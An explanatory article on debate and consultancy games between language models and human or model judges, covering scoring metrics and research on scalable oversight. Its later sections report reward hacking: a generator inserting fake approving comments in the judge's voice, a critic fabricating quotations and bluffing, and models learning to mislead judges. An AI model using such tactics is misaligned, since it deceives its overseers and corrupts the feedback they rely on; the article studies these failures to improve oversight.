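# Adversarial persuasion games between models and with humans: how they train and test argument, and which strategies win

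## What a persuasion game is and how it is scored

An adversarial persuasion game is a structured exchange in which at least one player is scored on how its words affect someone else's verdict or belief. The players can be people or large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Criminal trials and competitive debates are much older examples. With language models, researchers can run a game thousands of times, change one rule at a time, and train a model on the results.

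Researchers run persuasion games for different reasons. Some want a supervisor who knows less than a model to be able to check its answers, a problem they call scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue before a human judge for this purpose. Others want to know how far a chatbot can shift people's political opinions, or want to build a better persuader. A model can persuade, be persuaded, or judge, and *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 articles on computational persuasion, sorts the field by these three roles.

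### The parts of a game

Imagine a town that runs a ferry and is considering a bridge. An eighty-page engineers' report gives the costs of both. The disputed claim is that the bridge will cost the town less than the ferry over thirty years. The claim is either true or false, but few residents could say which.

To turn this into a game, a designer must decide who the players are and whether they choose their sides or are assigned them. The designer must also decide who gets to read the report (the private information), who speaks when, and whether the players address a judge or a target. A judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct or which side wins. A target is the person or model whose own belief the persuader is trying to change, and does not rule on the exchange.

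A game's payoffs shape how everyone plays. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds games from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution and the court start with the same estimate of how likely the defendant is to be guilty. The court then sees evidence over several rounds, and after each round it revises its estimate and chooses whether to convict or acquit. The prosecution does best when the court convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court does best when its decision matches the truth. Consultancy and debate have the same basic setup, in which a player rewarded for the verdict faces a judge who wants the truth.

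### Four formats

The simplest format has one persuader and one target. A resident rates her agreement with the bridge proposition from 0 to 100, chats with the persuader, and rates it again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this format in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare AI systems with skilled people. Their targets rated a UK policy stance, chatted with a persuader by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. Some of the human persuaders earned a bonus on each conversation that rose with their effect relative to the AI's, regardless of whether what they said was true.

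The target can also be a model. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which one model has ten rounds to talk another out of its initial belief. In another task, two models take opposite sides and try to convince each other. The paper calls this a debate, although there is no judge and each model is both persuader and target.

Consultancy replaces the target with a judge. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, such as that the bridge is cheaper. The judge asks it questions and then picks an answer. Experimenters usually assign the consultant its answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so the judge could not treat the consultant's position as evidence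 of which answer was right.

A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But a chatbot normally picks its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also examined open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about a source article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed would be right equally often in open consultancy, but would score exactly 50% in the assigned version.

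Debate adds a second player, who argues that the ferry is cheaper. In Khan and colleagues' setup, the debaters write for three rounds, then the judge reads the transcript and chooses. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so the researchers capped every transcript at 900 words, which gives each debater 150 words a turn and a lone consultant 300. They also tried an interactive version in which the judge can question the debaters between rounds. In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in their 2024 experiments, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, and its opponent argues for the other.

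A generator-critic debate starts from a question with no list of answers to choose from, such as what the bridge will cost over thirty years. The generator works out a figure and shows its calculation. The critic argues that the figure is wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this format on mathematics problems, calling the generator Alice and the critic Bob. A weaker model judges each exchange by voting eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so if she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25, before any penalties for format or length.

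Bob never has to defend an answer of his own, and his payoff rewards a successful attack even when Alice is right. The share of wrong answers depends on how good Alice is and falls as she learns, because no experimenter fixes it at one half.

### Turn order and private information

In a simultaneous debate, both players write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second player also reads what the opponent has just written. Suppose the bridge's advocate says in the final round that the report leaves out the cost of dredging the ferry channel. In a sequential debate, the ferry's advocate, going second, can reply, and the bridge's advocate has no turn left to answer.

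Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much speaking second helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate one another on 145 moral and opinion questions. In all but one of the sequential pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared sequential and simultaneous turns and found no significant difference.

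The findings are probably compatible, because Carro and colleagues counted wins by position, while Kenton and colleagues measured how often the judge was right. A bias towards the last speaker helps the correct side in some debates and hurts it in others, so it can distort win rates considerably while barely changing average accuracy. The questions also differed, and a moral dilemma gives a judge less to base a decision on than a problem with a correct answer. The size of the effect that Carro and colleagues found is also hard to estimate, because one model chose its side in their sequential debates, whereas every model argued both sides in the simultaneous ones.

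Even when debaters write simultaneously, one argument still appears above the other on the page. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. In a generator-critic debate, the critic cannot start until the generator has finished, so the designer can only choose who gets the last word. One variant that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2026 gives it to the generator, Alice, by adding a rebuttal.

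The other large design choice is whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. If the judge cannot open the engineers' report, the debaters are her only source for what is in it. Khan and colleagues set up their experiments this way, with questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The stories were roughly 7,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). A quotation tool checked each quoted passage against the story and marked exact matches as verified. The mark proves that the words are in the story but not that the debater chose them fairly, so the opponent has to quote any context that was left out. Some check of this sort is necessary because, as Irving and colleagues observed, two players cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if no one ever reveals the coin.

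The alternative is to show everyone the same material and use a judge who is less able than the players. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. A strong model played both debaters, and the judges were weaker models or people without expertise in the field.

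Whether the source text is hidden from the judge affects how to read a good result, because a judge who cannot see it starts out close to guessing and almost any honest information will help her. Kenton and colleagues tried both arrangements in 2024. Debate clearly improved on an unaided judge when there was a hidden article, for all but the weakest judge model, but the gains were small or absent when there wasn't one. They regard the hidden text as an artificial handicap, since the gap between people and much more capable AI systems would also lie in reasoning and knowledge, and a quotation tool can't close that kind of gap.

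In most of these experiments, the models also write out their reasoning before they argue, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees it.

### Training a model by having it play

Researchers can run a persuasion game with finished models or use the results to train models. In self-play, a model trains against itself or its own earlier versions. Self-play is appealing because the opponent improves along with the player. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice and Bob. It played each role in about half of every batch, with different instructions for each, and both halves updated the same network.

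Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward is based on another model's judgment, while other methods use human ratings or an answer key. RLAIF is cheap and works for tasks that have no answer key, but it also passes the judge's mistakes on to the model being trained.

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. In a persuasion game, it takes the form of judge exploitation, which means winning by triggering the judge's systematic errors. If the judge of the bridge question tends to trust answers with many figures, training will produce such answers whether or not the sums are right. To catch this, researchers need questions with known answers that they keep out of the reward. The sign of judge exploitation is a reward that holds or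 rises while the judge's verdicts become less accurate.

Many experiments use fewer resources by imitating the pressure to win without training any model. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to sixteen versions of an argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. This technique, called best-of-N sampling, makes the debater stronger without changing the model's weights, though it only approximates what long training might produce.

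### Win rate and Elo rating

Win rate is the share of matches in which the judge picks a given player's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a fair comparison has the players swap answers and averages the two results. If a debater wins 70 of 100 questions, then 50 after the two debaters swap answers, its average win rate is 60%. This figure measures success against that opponent in front of that judge. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key, so it can serve as a training signal on questions where nobody knows the truth.

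An Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, puts many players on one scale. It treats each player's skill as a number and predicts the chance that player 1 beats player 2 from the difference:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1) / 400))

On the Elo scale, a win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and a lead of 400 points to a win rate of about 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues used a tournament scored this way to rank 20 debaters without running every possible match.

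They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers, which does require an answer key. The gap between the two ratings shows how much arguing for the correct answer helps a debater with a particular judge. If a debater rates 100 points higher when defending correct answers, the formula predicts that in matches between two copies of it, the correct side will win 64% of the time, which is also the judge's accuracy in those matches.

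Win rates are hard to interpret in self-play because if Alice and Bob improve at the same pace, her win rate stays flat and training seems to have stalled. Kenton and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by matching saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of Bob, and vice versa. A later version has improved if it beats opponents that an earlier one could not.

### Attitude shift

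Attitude shift measures how much a target's opinion changes. Suppose a resident's agreement with the bridge proposition goes from 40 to 52. People who rate the same proposition twice do not always give the same number, and a pleasant chat about anything may shift their rating slightly, so researchers compare the change with that of a control group who had an unrelated conversation. If the control group moves up by 2 points, the effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Real studies average over many people because one person's rating is too noisy. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group talk with a chatbot about a neutral topic.

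Measuring belief only before and after a dialogue doesn't show how it changed along the way. A rise of 12 points could come from one striking message, or from a larger rise that partly reversed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) presents a tool that collects a belief report at successive turns of the dialogue, so researchers can see when the belief changed.

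### Judge accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. For assigned consultancy, it is the average of the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer and when it defends an incorrect one. If a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time, whichever answer it defends, she is right in 90% of the runs with a correct consultant and 10% of the runs with an incorrect one. Her accuracy is therefore 50%, even though the consultant's win rate is 90%.

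Accuracy after a debate does not by itself show that the debate helped, because the judge may already have known the answer. One solution is to compare these judges with others who answer unaided. Carro and colleagues (2026) instead recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. This shows which judges the debate corrected, which it misled, and which were right from the start.

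Accuracy has a further weakness when most answers are correct, as they will be once a generator gets good. Consider a judge who reviews 100 answers, of which 80 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 79 (true positives, TP) | 1 (false negative, FN) |
| Answer is wrong | 16 (false positives, FP) | 4 (true negatives, TN) |

Her accuracy is (79 + 4) / 100, or 83%, which is three points above the 80% she would have scored by accepting every answer unread. She caught only 4 of the 20 errors.

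The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (every verdict is wrong) through 0 (the verdicts are unrelated to the truth) to 1 (every verdict is right). Here it is (316 − 16) / √(95 × 80 × 20 × 5) ≈ 300 / 872, or about 0.34. A different judge might accept 66 of the correct answers and only 3 of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is also 83%, but her MCC is about 0.58 because she catches 17 of the 20 wrong answers. The difference matters for training because each wrong answer a judge accepts is rewarded and becomes slightly more likely. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

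### Winning, moving beliefs and helping a judge

Winning, changing beliefs and helping a judge reach the right answer are three different results. Suppose the engineers' report shows that the ferry is cheaper. The persuader who moved the resident from 40 to 52 changed a belief, but away from the truth. A debater who argues for the bridge and wins leaves the judge mistaken, while one who loses may still have brought out the figures that let the judge get it right.

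A debater can also win without changing anyone's mind. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, the judge's verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. They took this as a sign that the judge's prior leanings largely determined the verdicts. The debates produced win rates and Elo ratings, but no measure of the judge's accuracy, because the questions had no established answers.

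## The case that training models to win debates helps a weaker judge

A debater can win without helping the judge, but proponents of debate training argue that under the right rules, a model that gets better at winning also helps a weaker judge reach more accurate verdicts. Irving and colleagues first made this argument in 2018, when no language model could hold a serious debate. Researchers have since tested it by selecting a model's most persuasive arguments, then by training a small model to debate, and in August 2026 by training a much more capable one.

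### The 2018 argument

The argument starts from the limits of human supervision. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and judge a robot's backflip without being able to do one. Some answers are too difficult even to judge. A second system could point out their flaws, but a claimed flaw may be mistaken, and then someone has to point that out too. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

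In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so each agent benefits from exposing the other's false statements.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. Suppose two equally able agents are both honest, so each wins half the time. If one of them then tries a lie that survives the other's reply with probability p, lying raises that agent's win rate when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy only if, for every available lie, the opponent can find a reply that persuades the judge more often than not. If so, honest play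 by both agents is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and self-play may find it.

The judge doesn't have to master the subject, because the agents pick out the part that matters. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate covers only the passport, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches or temperatures. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

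Debate can reduce a large claim to one small enough for a weaker judge to check. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above it. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test that one number.

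Irving and colleagues generalised this by replacing the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that she has some statement x that keeps the judge on her side whatever reply y Bob makes. More rounds add more alternating steps of this kind. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge without any debaters could answer only the far easier problems in the class P. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since no trainable model could solve everything in PSPACE.

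The analogy also assumes that the honest player has enough computing power. Bob can catch Alice only if he knows which half of the range she has miscounted, and for very large numbers that may take an impossible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the original framework, the honest strategy may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest player can use exponentially many. Their protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper left open.

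The case also depends on the judge and the training. A judge may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what she already believes. The agents need to be about equally strong, or the better one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Self-play might also go in circles. Both agents could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. The first agent to start lying again would then win.

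The 2018 paper has one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though Irving and colleagues let the liar pick whichever false digit worked best. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

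In the original design, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose what to argue, so that the game wouldn't reward either one specifically for fooling the judge. Most later experimenters assign one debater the wrong answer. This makes the central claim easy to measure, because the judge's accuracy is the share of debates in which the wrong answer lost, but it also means that half of the debaters are practising deception. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports debates between people, relaxed the original rules in other ways. It let judges question the debaters between turns, and it took into account that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

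### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues supplied the first strong evidence from language models in 2024, with their hidden science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each presenting the most persuasive of sixteen drafts. The judges' accuracy was:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
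| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap left by hiding it.

The more important result for the training argument is that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues ranked their 20 debaters by how often they won, then had each one debate a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Higher-ranked debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but their advantage was larger on the right ones. The pattern held with judge models whose preferences had not been used to select the arguments.

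In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at deception. It is harder to establish why the same selection didn't help debaters with wrong answers, but the obvious difference is that a debater's opponent also gets sixteen drafts.

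Khan and colleagues also read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly. Most often, the debater with the right answer had argued its case weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. This is encouraging for debate training, since a better debater would choose better quotations.

The experiment picked the best of sixteen drafts instead of training the models to win debates. Picking among drafts can only find arguments that the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas thousands of training steps can produce tactics that the original model would almost never have tried. The models had also been through training that encourages honesty, so the results are weak evidence about models disposed to deceive. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a debater could invent a different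 plot in which its answer was right.

### Training by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a debater through self-play on the same kind of hidden-story questions. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model even then. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version was overconfident and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had been trained to persuade it, so they fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies.

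The debater first learned to imitate existing debate transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues then used a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score, r, was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end. The training target for preferring speech 1 to speech 2 was

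P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r1 − r2)))

with γ set to 7 for debates. If one speech led to an average confidence of 0.6 and the other to 0.5, the target was about 0.67. A difference of 0.3 would have given 0.89, so speeches that made a large difference taught the model more. The reward contained no information about which answer was correct.

After two rounds of this training, the model's estimated win rate against other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in a similar way. The consultants persuaded the judge in about 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

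Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out why debate did better. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time, averaged across all the saved versions. Accuracy was 72% when the judge rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the two ratings, and 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together. Debate, where each side can answer the other, reached 77%. So hearing both sides and comparing them directly accounted for 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. That leaves 2 points for anything the debaters gained by answering each other or training against an opponent.

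The 2018 argument depends on refutation, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the verdicts. Single-turn debates, where neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The researchers attribute the improvement to the judge seeing more evidence, since the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version that had only imitated transcripts. The consultant seemed to quote less as training went on, though that trend was noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first.

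What the debater learned also worked on a judge it had never trained against, an unmodified GPT-4o. Across saved versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge. Training against an opponent may discourage this, since an unsupported assertion looks worse next to one backed by good evidence.

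The debater in these experiments knew more than its judge but was otherwise the weaker model, so they didn't test whether a judge can supervise a more capable reasoner. The training also lasted only two rounds. A model that gained 4 points in that time might begin exploiting the judge in a much longer run, and Arnesen and colleagues left open the possibility that stronger debaters would find ways to confuse the judge.

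### A generator and a critic on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues addressed both gaps in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was frozen, so it couldn't adapt to what the players learned. Everyone could see the problem, and the judge was weaker because it was worse at mathematics. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

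In the main version, the model played both Alice, the generator, and Bob, the critic, and the judge's eight votes on Alice's final answer determined both players' rewards. In the single-player baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique and voted by the same procedure. A third set-up replaced the judge with an answer key to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback. The first two set-ups used the key only to measure results.

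The best accuracy that each set-up reached on held-out problems was:

| | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single player, weaker judge | 72.6% |
| Generator and critic, weaker judge | 74.7% |
| Single player, answer key | 77.3% |

The gap between the baseline and the answer key measures what the imperfect judge costs. Using the unrounded figures, the share of it that the critic recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

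That percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences and the answer-key result comes from one training run. If the true peak with an answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of the interval that Kenton and colleagues report, the critic would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. They also estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

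### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Kenton and colleagues rightly regard the 2-point gain as the less important result. In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The comparison above takes each run at its best point, which the researchers could identify only because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer would see the reward rising and keep training. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less.

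The judge's MCC, the measure of how well its verdicts track the truth, fell steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer in debate. This matters because MCC affects how much Alice gains by being right. The first judge in the earlier MCC example accepted 79 of 80 correct answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones. With that judge, Alice would earn an average of 0.99 for a correct answer and 0.80 for a wrong one, so being correct would add only 0.19 to her reward. The other judge accepted 66 of the 80 correct answers and 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so being correct would add 0.68. As a judge's MCC falls towards zero, this added reward disappears, and Alice can raise her reward only by becoming more convincing.

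Tricks that work on the judge also carry over easily to new problems. When the reward came from an answer key, the model scored much better on the problems it trained on than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the reward came from a model judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few. A model that discovers such an error on some training problems can therefore exploit it on nearly any other problem.

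The MCC comparison warrants caution because some of the delay in judge exploitation could reflect slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The three baseline runs differed in their random seeds, so they don't settle the matter. However, slower learning alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak or why Alice was behaving differently by the end. When the researchers matched saved versions against earlier and later opponents, both players seemed to have largely stopped improving after about 40% of training, with no sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

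### How the players' arguments changed

Without a critic, Alice learned to add remarks to her solutions in the voice of the judge, or of a Bob who wasn't there, saying that the reasoning was sound. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used more authoritative language, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes claimed that the problem was faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps.

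In one late example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She had assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. Alice followed her answer with many approving comments attributed to Bob and the judge. The real judge repeated the flawed reasoning and accepted it.

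With a critic present, Alice didn't develop the impersonation habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Bob conceded often at first but rarely by the end. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won him most of the votes. The judge kept working through the mathematics step by step.

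Some of Bob's objections were the kind that the 2018 argument relies on. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of a sum. She derived a lower limit and assumed that the sum could reach it. Bob replied in a short paragraph that the cubic equation has only one real root at that limit, but the problem requires three, so no solution exists there. The judge checked this and rejected Alice's answer. In another debate, Alice was right, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through the case and dismissed his objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often each kind of exchange occurred.

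Bob's instructions had little influence on his behavior after training. One version told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both versions of Bob became similarly adversarial and nit-picking, because training rewarded him for every vote against Alice, whether or not the vote was correct. Irving and colleagues had designed their game to avoid that incentive.

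The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. Early in training she obeyed, though her solutions sometimes mentioned that she was supposed to be wrong. Later she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. This happened with and without a critic, so the cause was the reward, which still favoured correct answers. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is probably much easier to train away than a learned tendency to deceive.

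Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and asking for the better one, but Alice exploited the judge sooner than in the baseline. Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, found that seeing two cases side by side gives most of the benefit of debate. But their two consultants always defended different answers, whereas two solutions by the same model may share a mistake, and Alice has no reason to point out the errors in either. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps also did worse than the baseline. Some early experiments with a critic that didn't learn matched the baseline at best, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

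### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In further runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. It could hardly solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the players told it. The baseline collapsed quickly. Adding a critique from Bob slowed the decline, and letting Alice rebut it slowed the decline further. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

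This result is the closest the experiment comes to the 2018 prediction that more rounds can make up for a judge's weakness. The arguments were less reassuring, because Bob mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. In the version without a rebuttal, Bob easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, she also used capitals and accusations.

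Even so, the judge went back to discussing mathematical details after reading both sides. In one debate, Bob vaguely urged it to examine a derivative that was correct. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and restated what it proved, and the judge accepted her answer. Kenton and colleagues see the better verdicts as tentative evidence that extra rounds help, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

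### Word limits and checkable answers

The main results depend on a word limit, which the 2018 argument doesn't explain. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic did learn to exploit the judge.

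A word limit can prevent a debater from explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words, and those are the errors for which a weak judge most needs help. Kenton and colleagues also found that Bob had trouble convincing the judge of the truth even when the reward favoured it. They froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He became reasonably good at saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes too erratic to learn from. In either case, a model can be better at assessing an answer than at conveying that assessment to its supervisor.

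Mathematics is a convenient but unusual test of debate because it has an answer key. The key let Kenton and colleagues see judge exploitation as it happened, but the tasks that most need debate, such as open-ended research or questions of value, have none. A persuasive but mistaken argument about a policy may also contain nothing as easy to check as a disputed step in a proof, which a judge can recompute. The mathematics problems could also be harder to judge than necessary, because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. When Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have to work out whether Alice had reached the right number by luck.

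## The case that training models to win teaches them to exploit the judge

The objection to debate training is that it rewards a model for convincing the judge, and so makes convincing outputs more likely. This improves accuracy as long as correct answers are also the most convincing ones. Otherwise the model just learns to convince. Suppose a judge approves a model's answers 70% of the time. Rechecking the arithmetic would raise that to 75%, while a more confident tone would raise it to 85%. Because the training algorithm uses only the judge's votes, it reinforces the tone more than the checking.

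Supporters of debate accept this argument for a model that faces a judge alone. In a post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues state flatly that a model trained against a model judge learns to fool it. The dispute is over whether adding an opponent helps. A critic can expose Alice's tricks, but its reward also depends on votes, so it has the same incentive to develop tricks.

Human judges can be exploited too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer. As Kenton and colleagues recount, Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) that this can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that year that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that nobody trained for, so the harm may go beyond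 wrong answers.

A model may need very few examples to pick up such tricks. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on a random fifth of the problems. When an answer key determined the reward, the model did noticeably worse on new problems than it had after training on the full set. When a model judge determined the reward, the reward on new problems fell much less. Learning to convince the judge evidently takes fewer examples than learning mathematics. They warn that even a small number of exploitable problems could have an outsized effect.

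### Why the win rate can hide it

A steady win rate between two improving players is compatible with a judge who is getting worse. Suppose Alice submits 100 solutions at two points in training, and 60 are correct each time:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's win rate | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Late | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0 |

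By the later point, Alice has become better at getting the judge to accept wrong answers, and Bob has become better at discrediting right ones. The two changes cancel out in the win rate. The judge now accepts 60% of both correct and incorrect solutions, so its verdicts do not indicate whether a solution is correct.

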